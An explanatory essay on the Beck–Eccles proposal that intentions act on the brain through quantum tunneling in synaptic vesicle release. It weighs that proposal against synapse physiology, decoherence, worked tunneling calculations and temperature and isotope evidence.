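# Quantum synaptic release and the quantum Zeno effect as proposed mechanisms for mind acting on brain

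## What physics and biology do these proposals rest on?

Some scientists have proposed that a non-physical mind could act on the brain through quantum synaptic release or the quantum Zeno effect. In 1992 the physicist Friedrich Beck and the neurophysiologist John Eccles suggested that an intention raises the chance that nerve endings release their chemical messenger, through a quantum event inside the ending. Henry Stapp, also a physicist, suggested that mental effort holds a pattern of brain activity in place, much as frequent measurement can slow change in a quantum system (the quantum Zeno effect). Interactionist dualism holds that the mind is not physical and that mind and body affect each other. Either mechanism would provide a physical site for that interaction.

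Dualists who hold that the mind acts on the brain need a physical site where it can do so. An arm rises because muscles contract, and they contract because motor neurons fire in response to other neurons. If the mind moves the arm, it must change something physical somewhere along that chain. The principle of causal closure, which says that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, rules this out. In classical physics, the present state of an isolated system and the laws of motion fix all its later states, so a mind that moved a single ion would break those laws. Quantum theory appears to be less deterministic. It gives a probability that a radioactive atom will decay within the next hour, but on the usual interpretation nothing fixes the moment of decay. As Clarke observes in *Neuroscience, quantum indeterminism and the Cartesian soul* (2014), people frequently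 invoke this indeterminism to explain how a disembodied soul might interact with the brain.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Approaches to Consciousness* (2004, revised 2024) also records an argument that physics was never causally closed, because the laws of nature do not supply the initial conditions from which any calculation starts. In classical physics, those conditions determine everything that follows, so this gap leaves a mind little room to influence later events, such as the lifting of an arm. The quantum gap is more useful because it recurs with each undetermined event. But statistical laws still constrain large numbers of quantum events even where nothing determines the individual ones, and randomness alone does not make an event willed.

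### One impulse through a synapse

Most signals between cortical neurons cross a chemical synapse, a junction with a narrow cleft between the sending and receiving cells. The sending terminal stores its transmitter, often glutamate, in small membrane-bound packets called vesicles. Before an impulse arrives, some vesicles are already attached to the active zone, the patch of membrane where release happens. The review *Synaptopathy* calls this attachment "docking" and uses "priming" for the molecular steps that then make a docked vesicle ready for release. During priming, three SNARE proteins begin to wind together: synaptobrevin in the vesicle membrane, and syntaxin-1 and SNAP-25 at the cell membrane. The bundle they form ties the vesicle to the cell membrane, with which it will fuse. Synaptotagmin-1, a calcium sensor on the vesicle, binds to the partly wound bundle. In *Evaluation of synaptotagmin‐1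 action models by all‐atom molecular dynamics simulations*, Rizo, Jaczynska and Rosenmund (2025) describe the whole assembly as hindering fusion but ready to trigger it.

The impulse briefly changes the voltage across the terminal's membrane, which opens calcium channels. A resting neuron keeps its internal calcium at 50 to 100 nanomolar. Close to an open channel, the concentration climbs to 50 to 100 micromolar, roughly a thousand times higher, according to McCarthy and Kavalali (2024), in *Nano-organization of synaptic calcium signaling*, and it drops rapidly with distance from the pore. Few channels and ions are involved. At the junction between nerve and muscle in the frog, recordings combined with computer modelling gave an average of two to six open channels per active zone for each impulse. At least five calcium ions must act together to cause release. Another estimate is about twelve,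 assuming three SNARE bundles with two synaptotagmins each and two ions on each synaptotagmin. One model predicted a release probability of 0.3 for a vesicle 30 nanometres from the open channel and 0.1 for a vesicle 50 nanometres away.

When calcium binds to synaptotagmin, the vesicle and cell membranes fuse and transmitter is released into the cleft. This fusion and release, called exocytosis, takes less than 60 microseconds at fast synapses. Nobody yet knows how calcium binding triggers fusion. Rizo and colleagues simulated a vesicle and a membrane atom by atom and found that synaptotagmin's calcium-binding parts hindered the SNAREs when placed at the point of contact, which supports the idea that synaptotagmin acts from a distance. In their earlier simulation, SNARE bundles without synaptotagmin fused the two membranes in under two microseconds, at about 40 degrees above body temperature.

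The transmitter then drifts across the cleft and opens ion channels in the receiving cell, slightly shifting its voltage. Sometimes an impulse arrives and no vesicle fuses, so none of this happens. The release probability is the chance that an impulse reaching a synapse causes a vesicle to release its contents. Beck and Eccles proposed that the mind acts on this probability.

### Measured release probabilities

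Physiologists measure the probability of release by making one neuron fire repeatedly in a slice of living brain tissue and recording the response of a second neuron connected to it. If the connection has N release sites, and each releases with probability p and adds q to the response when it does, the average response is Npq and the variance is Np(1 − p)q². Experimenters vary p by changing the calcium in the bath, then calculate N, p and q from how the variance rises and falls with the average. In *Loose coupling between Ca2+ channels and release sensors as a synaptic correlate*, Bornschein, Schwarze and colleagues (2026) used this method in mice on pairs of large pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. In *Structural Properties of Synaptic Transmission and Temporal Dynamics*, Rollenhagen, Ohana and colleagues (2018) studied similar pairs in rats and calculated p from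 the variability of the responses and the number of contacts between the cells.

| Connection between pyramidal neurons | Release probability | Sites or contacts | Impulses with no response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse prefrontal cortex (Bornschein and colleagues) | 0.50 | 2.1 sites | 16% |
| Mouse somatosensory cortex (Bornschein and colleagues) | 0.66 | 8 sites | 0% |
| Rat somatosensory cortex (Rollenhagen and colleagues) | 0.43 | about 3.5 contacts | 25% |

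The mouse figures are medians, and the rat figures are averages. The probability ranged from 0.18 to 0.77 across the rat connections, so no single value applies to all cortical synapses.

The last column depends on N as much as on p. If the sites act independently, the whole connection fails only when every site fails, which has probability (1 − p)^N. That probability is about a quarter for two sites with p = 0.50. For eight sites with p = 0.66, it is well under one in a thousand, so the connection almost never fails even though each site fails about a third of the time.

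These figures are probably higher than they would be in a living animal. The experiments bathed the slices in 2 millimolar calcium, whereas *A calcium-based plasticity model for predicting long-term potentiation and depression* gives 1 to 1.3 millimolar for the living brain, and less calcium means less release. When Rollenhagen and colleagues raised the calcium to 2.5 millimolar, the average release probability rose from 0.43 to 0.55. The review *Noisy Synaptic Conductance* gives a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for central synapses, with experiments in living animals towards the low end. The failure rates of rodent connections also may not apply to people. At synapses from pyramidal cells onto one type of inhibitory neuron, Molnár, Rózsa and colleagues (2016), in *Human pyramidal to interneuron synapses are mediated by multi-vesicular release*, counted 6.2 release sites per active zone in human tissue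 and 1.6 in rats.

### The quantum concepts in one example

Picture a single electron and two neighbouring wells, left and right, with a barrier between them that the electron lacks the energy to climb. A marble in the left well would stay there for good. An electron can pass through the barrier, and this passage is tunneling. (The example is only an illustration, though the trigger that Beck and Eccles proposed for vesicle release also has two states and a barrier.)

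The electron does not jump across at some moment. Left to itself, it passes into a superposition, a quantum state that combines both alternatives:

state = a × (left) + b × (right)

The numbers a and b are called amplitudes. An electron that starts on the left has a = 1 and b = 0. As it tunnels, a shrinks as the cosine of a steadily growing angle and b grows as its sine (with a suitable convention for the signs). The Schrödinger equation governs this change, which involves no chance. T is the time at which a has fallen to 0.8 and b has risen to 0.6.

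Chance enters when the electron's position is measured. By the Born rule, the probability of finding the electron in a given well is the square of the amplitude's magnitude, which is 0.64 for the left well and 0.36 for the right. The density matrix is a table of these probabilities and the products of the two different amplitudes.

| At time T | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 0.64 | 0.48 |
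| **Right** | 0.48 | 0.36 |

The diagonal entries, from top left to bottom right, are the probabilities. The two entries of 0.48 are the coherences, which mean that the alternatives can still interfere.

Asking the electron a yes-or-no question, such as "Is it on the right?", corresponds to a mathematical operation called a projection, which keeps the right-hand part of the state and deletes the rest. If ρ is the density matrix and P is the projection, the probability of a yes is tr(Pρ), in the notation of *On the foundations of quantum theory* (Ydri, 2018), where "tr" means the sum of the diagonal entries. Here that sum is 0.36. After a yes, the matrix becomes PρP divided by 0.36, which has a 1 in the bottom right corner and zeros everywhere else. This replacement of several alternatives by one outcome is called collapse. Stapp treats posing the question and selecting the answer as separate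 processes, and he gives the mind its role in posing the question.

In a cell, the electron is always surrounded by other molecules, which the description so far leaves out. Nearby molecules shift one way if the electron is on the left and another way if it is on the right, so the combined state is 0.8 × (left, surroundings shifted one way) + 0.6 × (right, surroundings shifted the other way). For the electron by itself, this multiplies each coherence by the overlap between the two states of the surroundings, an effect called decoherence. The overlap equals 1 when the two states are identical and falls to 0 as they become fully distinguishable.

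| After decoherence | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 0.64 | 0 |
| **Right** | 0 | 0.36 |

Anyone who looks at the electron now will still find it on the right 36 times in a hundred, because the loss of coherence shows up only later. Suppose that nobody looks and the electron tunnels undisturbed for a second period of length T. It can end up in the right-hand well by two routes, crossing in the second period or crossing in the first and staying there. If its coherences are intact, the amplitudes of the routes add to give 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the probability of finding it on the right is the square, about 0.92. After decoherence the routes no longer interfere, so their probabilities add instead, giving 0.64 × 0.36 + 0.36 × 0.64, or about 0.46, half as much.

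Decoherence therefore removes the coherences but leaves both probabilities. Collapse, not decoherence, selects the left or the right. Decoherence is hard to avoid in living tissue. In a passage quoted in Discover's *Could quantum mechanics save the soul?*, Clarke writes that biologists think coherence is rare or exceedingly brief because molecular noise in cells tends to destroy it. How long coherence lasts in the brain has to be calculated, and the answer is disputed.

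### Whether collapse happens at all

The mathematics above correctly predicts how often each outcome occurs in the laboratory, but physicists who accept it disagree about whether collapse is a real event. Ydri writes that no known physics accounts for collapse, and he lists the surroundings, the mind of an observer, and the structure of space and time at the smallest scales as possible causes. Collapse may also never occur. In the many-worlds interpretation, the Schrödinger equation always holds and both outcomes happen, each in its own branch of reality. In Bohmian mechanics, the electron always has a definite position, and a deterministic law governs its motion.

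This disagreement matters to the dualist because quantum mechanics leaves room for a mind to act only if collapse is real and nothing physical settles its outcome. If many-worlds or Bohmian mechanics is right, the physical world contains no undetermined outcome for a mind to select, and causal closure is about as secure as it was in classical physics. A few physicists have given the mind a role in collapse itself. Fritz London and Edmond Bauer proposed in 1939 that consciousness completes a measurement, and Eugene Wigner later argued that it affects the physical state of the thing measured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this appeal to mental states "highly speculative", while granting that physics has not finally explained measurement.

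### Chance that needs no quantum theory

The decohered table could also describe an ordinary situation. Suppose someone puts a marble in one of two boxes, with a 64 percent chance of choosing the left, and tells nobody which. An outsider's best description has 0.64 and 0.36 on the diagonal and zeros off it. Here the chance is only ignorance, since the marble is in one box the whole time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this kind of randomness, which expresses a lack of knowledge, from quantum randomness, which most physicists take to be a feature of nature.

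A record of releases and failures at a synapse gives only the diagonal of the density matrix, which holds the probabilities of those outcomes. The release probability of 0.43 in rats would be the same whether tunneling or heat produced it. At body temperature, every molecule in the terminal is in constant, irregular motion. Channels open and close at random, and calcium ions wander on their way to the sensor. *Effect of noise in processing of visual information* lists both as sources of noise at a synapse, along with vesicles that fuse spontaneously. Because only two to six open channels and perhaps a dozen ions are involved, these random variations do not average out. McCarthy and Kavalali describe evidence that the random opening of single channels, without an impulse, accounts for part of the release in a resting terminal.

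Some of the apparent randomness in release may come from unmeasured differences in the state of the terminal. *Incomplete synaptic vesicle priming functionally disconnects CA1 pyramidal cells* reports that in one hippocampal neuron, only 15 of 45 terminals released detectable glutamate on the first impulse of a series, and 23 of the other 30 did so on later impulses. An observer who saw only the first impulse might attribute the silence of those 23 to chance. The paper, as its title indicates, attributes such silence to vesicles that were not fully primed. The review *Stochasticity Versus Determinacy in Neurobiology* makes the general point that truly random processes become harder to distinguish from many hidden influences as one moves up from single channels to synapses and whole cells.

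To single out the vesicle as the place where a mind acts on the brain, a defender of quantum release would have to identify a particular step in exocytosis and show that tunneling, rather than heat, determines whether it happens. The defender could argue that the jostling molecules are themselves quantum objects, so thermal chance may have quantum indeterminacy underneath it. But the same is true of any liquid, so this gives no reason to single out the vesicle.

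## How did Beck and Eccles link intention to vesicle release?

John Eccles, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on synapses, was a dualist long before he wrote about quantum physics. In *The Self and Its Brain* (1977), he and the philosopher Karl Popper divided reality into World 1, which contains matter and energy, and World 2, which contains thoughts, feelings and other experiences. They held that these worlds act on each other in certain "liaison areas" of the cortex, but they did not propose a mechanism. As late as 1982, Eccles wrote only that the mind influences a complex system of interacting neurons. In *The Effect of Silent Thinking on the Cerebral Cortex*, a later essay from the 1980s, he grouped that statement with his colleagues' "nebular" hypotheses and proposed a specific site instead.

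### From liaison areas to the vesicular grid

Eccles sought evidence that thought acts on the brain in measurements of blood flow in the cortex, which rises where neurons are more active. The physiologist Per Roland and his colleagues taught volunteers a sequence of finger taps. When the volunteers performed the sequence, blood flow rose in the areas that move and sense the hand, and also in the supplementary motor area, a region largely on the inner side of the frontal lobe. When they only rehearsed it mentally, with muscle recordings confirming that they did not move, blood flow rose in the supplementary motor area alone. Eccles took this as evidence that thought had acted on neurons. But a materialist, who holds that the rehearsal is itself activity in neurons, expects the same result. Each recording also covered about 45 seconds, far too long to show whether the thought or the firing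 came first.

Critics objected that a mind acting on matter would have to supply energy, which the conservation laws forbid. Eccles found an answer in a 1984 book by the physicist Henry Margenau, who compared the mind to the probability field of quantum mechanics, which carries neither energy nor matter. On Margenau's account, the brain is always poised among several possible changes, each with its own probability. The organism supplies the energy for whichever change occurs, so the mind "would not be called upon to furnish energy". Eccles (1986), in *Do Mental Events Cause Neural Events Analogously to the Probability Fields*, adopted the comparison and argued that mental events must act on neural events at their "most subtle and plastic level", which he took to be the synapse.

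Within the synapse, Eccles chose the presynaptic vesicular grid. Electron microscopists had described vesicles in a hexagonal pattern on the inner face of the sending terminal, between dense projections in a triangular pattern. By his count, the grid holds 30 to 50 of the roughly 20,000 vesicles in a terminal. An impulse releases at most one of them, and often none. Eccles concluded that the vesicles in a grid do not act independently, and he likened the grid to a crystal. Georgiev explains in *The Causal Consciousness* that this order mattered to the argument because ordered quantum systems can show correlations over long distances. The inference now looks weaker because only primed vesicles can fuse, which by itself explains why most vesicles in the grid are not released, and because the human synapses that Molnár and colleagues studied release several vesicles at once.

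In 1990 Eccles proposed that consciousness consists of elementary units, which he named psychons, and that each psychon belongs to one "dendron", a bundle of dendrites (the branches on which neurons receive their inputs) with many synapses. In *The Eccles-Beck Approach*, Henry Stapp describes this proposal as the first of three parts of Eccles's theory. The other two are the claim that quantum effects enter the brain through exocytosis and Beck's physical model of how they do so. A microscopist can look for dendrons, but Eccles gave no way to detect or count psychons apart from their dendrons.

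The first attempt to show that quantum effects could matter at the grid was a short calculation based on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. The more precisely a particle's position is fixed, the less definite its velocity, and this effect shrinks as mass grows. A whole vesicle has a mass of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ grams, but Eccles argued that release requires only a small patch of membrane to move, with a mass of about 10⁻¹⁸ grams. If the patch's position is uncertain by one nanometre, its velocity is uncertain by about 10 nanometres per tenth of a millisecond, which he considered about right for opening a pore.

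The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out heat. At body temperature, an object with the mass of that patch jiggles at about 2 metres per second, roughly 20,000 times the quantum uncertainty in its velocity. Smith (2008), in *Synapses, Quantum Theory and Panpsychism*, writes that Eccles soon realised that thermal motion would overwhelm any quantum effect on the vesicle itself. For quantum mechanics to matter, it had to act on something much lighter that triggered the release.

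In the 1970s, the physicist Evan Harris Walker proposed that electrons tunnel across the cleft between two neurons and that consciousness helps select the outcome. Beck and Eccles later proposed that tunneling occurs inside the sending terminal, just before a vesicle opens.

### A trigger behind a barrier

Beck and Eccles's 1992 paper, *Quantum aspects of brain activity and the role of consciousness*, starts from the fact that most impulses do not release a vesicle. The measurements behind this, cited by Georgiev, put the release probability at 0.16 to 0.30 for terminals on hippocampal pyramidal cells, lower than in the cortical slices described earlier. Beck and Eccles inferred that some barrier stands between an impulse's arrival and the opening of a vesicle.

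Beck and Eccles modelled release as a quasi-particle crossing a barrier. A quasi-particle is a joint motion of many atoms or electrons that physicists can treat as a single particle with its own mass. The quasi-particle's position, q, measures progress towards release. Before the impulse, the trigger is inactive. The impulse puts the grid into a metastable state, which can last for a while but can also give way to a state of lower energy. In the model, the quasi-particle then sits in a well, separated from the far side by a barrier of height V(q). If it crosses before the metastable state ends, irreversible exocytosis follows. Otherwise, the impulse passes and the vesicle stays shut.

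A particle can cross such a barrier by gaining enough energy from heat to go over the top, or it can tunnel through. The rate of thermal crossing depends steeply on temperature, while the rate of pure tunneling does not depend on temperature. According to Georgiev, Beck and Eccles chose tunneling because thermal crossing is largely uncontrolled, whereas small changes in the particle's energy or in the barrier can finely adjust tunneling. This makes tunneling attractive to someone looking for a control point, but it is not evidence that synapses use it.

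Some later writers treat the low release probability itself as evidence of a quantum process. *Quantum information theoretic approach to the mind-brain problem* (2020) infers directly from a release probability below one that a quantum particle tunnels through a barrier. This does not follow, because heat could produce the same probability.

### How light the trigger must be

Beck and Eccles did derive one general limit, on the mass of the trigger. They compared two energies, which Johnstone and Alegaonkar (2023), in *Understanding Physical Processes in Describing a State of Consciousness*, set out as follows:

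thermal energy: E_th = ½ k_B T

quantum energy: E₀ = (2πħ/Δq)² / 2M

Here T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. M is the mass of the particle, Δq is the width of the region that confines it, and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. A confined particle has quantum energy because it cannot be completely at rest. By the uncertainty principle, its momentum must have some spread, which gives it energy of motion. That energy is larger for lighter particles and narrower regions.

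If E₀ is much larger than E_th, quantum behaviour dominates. If it is much smaller, heat does. Setting the two equal gives the critical mass:

M_c = (2πħ)² / (Δq² k_B T)

Beck and Eccles used a temperature of 300 kelvin, close to body temperature, and a width of one ångström (a tenth of a nanometre, about the size of a hydrogen atom). This gives an upper mass limit of about 10⁻²³ grams, or six hydrogen atoms. A whole vesicle is nearly three million times too heavy, and the patch of membrane in Eccles's earlier estimate is about 100,000 times too heavy, so the trigger has to be an event on the scale of single atoms. Georgiev gives their calculated mass as exactly that of one hydrogen atom, which is below the six-atom limit.

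The limit is sensitive to the particle's assumed width and to how that width is converted into a momentum. It falls with the square of the width, so a particle spread over two ångströms must weigh less than 1.6 hydrogen atoms to be in the quantum regime, and one spread over a nanometre must weigh less than about a sixteenth of a hydrogen atom. Beck and Eccles used 2πħ/Δq for the momentum. Using ħ/(2Δq), the smallest momentum spread that the uncertainty principle allows, lowers the limit by a factor of about 160, to 0.04 hydrogen atoms. A hydrogen atom would then be in the thermal regime, but an electron, which is about 1,800 times lighter, would be in the quantum regime in either case.

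### The tunneling formula with numbers

The model uses a standard approximation for the rate at which a particle escapes from a well by tunneling:

k ≈ ω₀ × exp( −(2/ħ) ∫ √(2M[V(q) − E₀]) dq ), with the integral running from a to b

The expression exp(−x) means 2.718 raised to the power −x, so it shrinks quickly as x grows. The formula multiplies the number of times per second the particle strikes the barrier by its chance of getting through on each strike.

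Nobody has identified the quasi-particle, so nobody has measured its barrier or how long the trigger stays ready. The example below therefore uses the 1992 values for mass, confinement and temperature and assumes, for illustration, a flat-topped barrier one ångström wide and a ready time of one picosecond (a trillionth of a second). The barrier's height is set to give a release probability of 0.25, which is within the range that Beck and Eccles had in mind.

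| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| M | mass of the quasi-particle | one hydrogen atom |
| E₀ | its energy in the well | 0.082 electronvolts |
| ω₀ | strikes on the barrier per second, equal to E₀/ħ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| a, b | positions of the barrier's two edges | 1 ångström apart |
| V(q) − E₀ | height of the barrier above the particle's energy | 0.019 electronvolts |
| k | crossings per second | 2.9 × 10¹¹ |

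An electronvolt is a unit of energy used for single particles. With these values, the exponent is −6.07, so the particle gets through on about one strike in 430. It strikes the barrier about 124 times in one picosecond. The expected number of crossings in that time is 0.29, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.29), or 0.25.

The barrier's width appears in the exponent, so a small change in width greatly changes the release probability if the height and the time stay the same.

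| Barrier width (ångströms) | Release probability |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 1.1 | 0.15 |
| 1.2 | 0.08 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 |
| 2.0 | 0.0007 |

Changing the barrier by a tenth of an ångström moves the probability from 0.25 to 0.41 or to 0.15. This fine control attracted Beck, but atoms in a protein at body temperature typically wander by several tenths of an ångström, so the same sensitivity makes the trigger vulnerable to heat. Nobody has measured the barrier, and a slight change to it lets the model match almost any observed release probability, so agreement with the hippocampal figures does little to support the model.

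The barrier in the example also rises only 0.019 electronvolts above the particle's energy, less than the typical energy of thermal motion, k_B T, which is 0.026 electronvolts. Heat would carry the particle over the barrier about 200 times more often than the particle would tunnel through. A thinner barrier could be higher and still give the same release probability, but for a hydrogen atom, tunneling becomes more frequent than thermal crossing only when the barrier is thinner than about a third of an ångström. The critical mass does not rule out thermal crossing, because its formula compares the thermal energy with the particle's energy in the well and omits the barrier.

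### Beck's electron version

A lighter particle largely removes that difficulty. Beck and Eccles (1998), in *Quantum Processes in the Brain*, described the trigger as the transfer of an electron in the synaptic membrane. In a 2003 version that Stapp quotes in *The Eccles-Beck Approach*, Beck wrote that an incoming impulse excites "some electronic configuration" to a metastable level. As before, a barrier V(q) separates this level from the state that leads to exocytosis.

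With the same number of strikes and the same release probability as in the example, electron tunneling is faster than thermal crossing for barriers up to about 15 ångströms thick. Such distances are realistic, since electrons tunnel between sites more than ten ångströms apart in the proteins that cells use for respiration. In Walker's version, electrons had to tunnel across the synaptic cleft, which is about 200 ångströms wide. A one-electronvolt barrier that thick would let through about one electron in 10⁸⁹ attempts, unless molecules in the cleft served as stepping stones.

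In electron transfer, a process chemists understand well, an electron moves from one molecule, the donor, to another, the acceptor. The electron's energy on each molecule depends on how the surrounding atoms are arranged, and heat keeps those atoms moving. When their motion makes the two energies equal, the electron can tunnel across. The atoms then settle around its new position, which traps it there. So even in this version, heat affects the timing, because the atoms must first reach the right arrangement.

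Replacing the quasi-particle with an electron made the trigger more physically plausible, but Beck had still not named the molecules involved. His phrase "some electronic configuration" identifies neither a donor nor an acceptor, and it leaves open how the arrival of one electron would open a vesicle. To fill this gap, Georgiev and Glazebrook proposed that the quasi-particle is a Davydov soliton, a packet of vibration that travels along a protein helix without spreading out. Johnstone and Alegaonkar give its mass as about 5 percent of a hydrogen atom's, and in this account it acts on the SNARE proteins, which have a known role in release. Experiments on real synapses would have to determine whether any such trigger exists.

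Stapp thought Beck's tunneling was unnecessary because quantum uncertainty already enters with the calcium ions. An ion passes through a channel less than a nanometre wide, and by the uncertainty principle this confinement makes its direction of travel uncertain. By the time it reaches the vesicle, its quantum state has spread over an area much larger than the site that triggers release, so the state includes both the ion hitting the site and missing it. Smith replies that the channel opens to more than two nanometres at its wider end, and that release requires four or five ions on each of some fifteen sensor molecules. Stapp and Beck still agree that the terminal ends up in a quantum state containing both "release" and "no release".

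### How an intention enters

At the end of the picosecond in the worked example, the trigger is in a superposition of having crossed and not having crossed. The Born rule gives a probability of 0.25 for crossing and 0.75 for not crossing, and collapse selects one outcome. Beck and Eccles brought in the mind at this point. They wrote in their 1992 paper that an intention "becomes neurally effective by momentarily increasing the probability of exocytosis" in selected areas of the cortex, as quoted in Closer to Truth's *Beck-Eccles's Quantum Processes in the Synapse*.

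That sentence allows two readings. An intention might change the barrier, for instance by narrowing it from 1.0 to 0.9 ångströms, which would raise the release probability from 0.25 to 0.41. But then the mind would be moving atoms, which would require the energy that Margenau's comparison was meant to make unnecessary. Alternatively, an intention might leave the barrier and quantum state unchanged and affect only which outcome occurs. *Mental intervention in quantum scattering of ions without violating conservation laws* (2024) calls the wording "a little unfortunate", since changing a probability generally involves a change of energy, and argues that the rest of Beck and Eccles's paper supports the second reading. The 1992 abstract also supports it by attributing the increase to "quantal selection". On this reading, the mind selects release on occasions when the Born rule makes release unlikely.

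The second reading conserves energy but conflicts with the Born rule if the selection happens regularly. Stapp's own theory avoids this conflict. As he explains in *The Eccles-Beck Approach*, mental effort leaves the probabilities of the outcomes unchanged and instead changes how often a question is put to the brain.

Releasing one extra vesicle shifts the receiving cell's voltage only slightly, and Eccles called the effect "many orders of magnitude too small" to alter the pattern of activity even in a small part of the brain. He therefore proposed that an intention acts on a great many terminals at once. A pyramidal cell in the cortex has about 10,000 synapses on its dendritic spines, and he supposed that the mind influences all those active at the time, on that cell and on many others with similar functions. The excited cells then activate their neighbours through ordinary connections.

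Large numbers also make the influence reliable. Suppose that an intention raises the release probability from 0.25 to 0.30. At one synapse this adds one release in every twenty impulses, too few to notice among the ordinary failures. If 1,000 synapses on a cell each receive an impulse, the expected number of releases rises from 250 to 300. If the synapses act independently, chance typically moves the actual number by about 14 in either direction, so the 50 extra releases clearly strengthen the cell's input.

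The example works only if the intention's effects at all 1,000 synapses add up. Some of a neuron's inputs excite it and others inhibit it, so more release from both kinds would partly cancel out. An intention to speak must also reach different cells from an intention to raise an arm. Smith asks how the will selects the right synapses. In Eccles's theory, the answer is that each psychon already belongs to its own dendron. This assigns the mind to the correct bundle of synapses by definition, but doesn't explain how a particular intention came to be paired with the cells that carry it out.

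Eccles predicted from the model that the mind can do nothing where no impulses arrive, because it can only alter what an impulse does when it arrives. He pointed to a form of coma in which injury to the midbrain shuts off the system that keeps the cortex active, and consciousness disappears. The prediction is correct, but it does not favour dualism, because anyone who thinks that consciousness depends on activity in the cortex, or is that activity, would predict the same.

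### What the physics leaves open

Beck calculated how a light particle would behave behind a barrier of a given shape, but nothing in his equations represents an intention. Smith notes that when Beck returned to the subject in 1996, he stressed that he was treating the biophysics and not the philosophical problem. The link to the mind came from a more general idea about collapse. According to *The beta-neurexin/neuroligin-1 interneuronal intrasynaptic adhesion is essential for quantum brain dynamics*, Beck saw in collapse a "non-causal logic" that might help explain consciousness, and he suggested that this logic affects the brain through probabilistic release. Beck and Eccles likewise called conscious action "essentially related" to collapse.

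To link intention to an undetermined release, Eccles had to assume that a non-physical mind exists, that it can select outcomes, and that it does so at thousands of suitable synapses at once. The tunneling calculation does not depend on any of these assumptions.

Other models show this separation clearly because they use a quantum trigger to address ordinary questions in cell biology. *Can single electrons initiate fusion of biological membranes?* proposes that an electron in an amino acid close to the two membranes takes up energy and passes it on, which starts opening the pore. *Quantum Tunneling–Gated Vesicle Fusion*, a 2025 preprint, uses the joint transfer of a proton and an electron to explain why some vesicles fuse almost immediately after calcium enters and others only after a long delay.

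## Does vesicle release depend on quantum tunneling?

Tunneling and heat can both produce the same release probability, so the evidence has to come from how release changes with conditions. The most informative conditions are temperature and mass. Heat carries a system over a barrier at a rate given by the Arrhenius equation:

k = A × exp(−E_a / RT)

E_a is the activation energy needed to cross the barrier, R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. A reflects how often the system is in a position to cross. With an activation energy of 60 kilojoules per mole, warming from 22 to 32 °C multiplies the rate by about 2.2. Physiologists call the factor for a ten-degree rise the Q10. The rate at which a particle tunnels from its lowest energy level through a rigid barrier would have a Q10 of 1.

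The test for mass uses deuterium, a form of hydrogen with twice the mass and almost the same chemistry. In the worked example of a hydrogen atom behind a one-ångström barrier, doubling the mass alone cuts the release probability from 0.25 to about 0.02. The ratio of the hydrogen rate to the deuterium rate is called the kinetic isotope effect. Without tunneling, this ratio is at most about seven for breaking a carbon–hydrogen bond at room temperature, so a much larger ratio suggests tunneling. The test works only if hydrogen itself tunnels. In Beck's later version an electron tunnels, and its mass is the same whichever isotope surrounds it, so a negative result would be little evidence against that version.

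Temperature dependence can be a misleading test for tunneling. Electron tunneling can speed up steeply with warming because it depends on the motion of the surrounding atoms, and a process without tunneling can have a Q10 near 1 if its energy barrier is low. *Cooling Reduces cAMP-Stimulated Exocytosis and Adiponectin Secretion at a Ca2+-Dependent Step* reports that exocytosis in fat cells has a Q10 of 3.3 with calcium present and 1.4 without it. The activation energies are 53 and 5.7 kilojoules per mole, respectively, and the paper interprets the lower value as a small energy requirement.

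### Release at different temperatures

Barrett, Barrett and colleagues (1978) cooled frog nerve-muscle junctions, then warmed them by 4 to 10 degrees with a laser pulse. The warming took less than half a millisecond and ended before they stimulated the nerve, leaving the terminal little time to adjust in other ways. The number of vesicles released per impulse had an average Q10 of about 3.9 between 1 and 18 °C. If a single barrier were responsible, its activation energy would be about 90 kilojoules per mole. This temperature dependence is far from the flat response expected of tunneling through a rigid barrier, though the junctions were cold and the bath was low in calcium.

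Transmitter release varies less simply with temperature in warmer preparations. In *The effect of temperature change upon transmitter release, facilitation and post‐tetanic potentiation*, Hubbard, Jones and Landau recorded from rat diaphragm between 7 and 40 °C. Both spontaneous release and release after an impulse peaked near 20 °C and again above 39 °C. Particles crossing a single barrier, whether over it or through it, would not produce two peaks, so several processes must contribute.

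Huson, van Boven and colleagues (2019, *Synaptotagmin-1 enables frequency coding by suppressing asynchronous release*) measured spontaneous release in cultured hippocampal neurons. Between 22 and 32 °C, the rate rose from 9.7 to 22.3 events per second, which implies an activation energy of about 63 kilojoules per mole if a single barrier limits release. When they removed most of the synaptotagmin-1, the calcium sensor, the rate rose from 9.0 to 56.4 over the same range, which implies about 137 kilojoules per mole. Since losing one protein more than doubles the apparent activation energy, neither figure can be the height of the fusion barrier. The samples were small, with nine and seven neurons respectively.

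Release after a single impulse, the event that Beck and Eccles modelled, hardly changed between the two temperatures. This is the temperature result most favourable to tunneling, but it can be explained without it. The amount released depends on how much calcium enters and how long it stays, as well as on how fast vesicles fuse. Warming shortens the impulse and speeds the removal of calcium, which can offset faster fusion. Some synapses also respond differently. *Temperature effects on synaptic transmission and neuronal function in the visual thalamus* reports that, in recordings from seven cells, warming raised the release probability where nerve fibres from the eye reach the thalamus.

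### The energy needed for fusion

Two membranes have to bend, shed the water bound to their surfaces and overcome the repulsion between their charges before they can merge. Estimates of the resulting energy barrier range from 25 to 35 k_BT, or about 0.7 to 0.9 electronvolts. The barrier in the worked example was 0.019 electronvolts, about forty times lower.

Eccles's patch of membrane is too heavy to tunnel through such a barrier at any useful rate. For a barrier 30 k_BT high and one nanometre wide, the tunneling factor is roughly exp(−300,000), whereas the corresponding factor in the thermal rate is exp(−30), about one in ten trillion.

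The SNARE proteins supply most of the energy for fusion as they wind together. Biophysicists who pulled on single SNARE bundles with laser tweezers found that the last stage of winding proceeds against a force of roughly 15 piconewtons and releases about 35 k_BT. One bundle therefore releases about enough energy to fuse two membranes. It takes about a second to do so alone, but a handful of bundles together can do it in a tenth of a millisecond. By these estimates, there is no energy shortfall for tunneling to make up.

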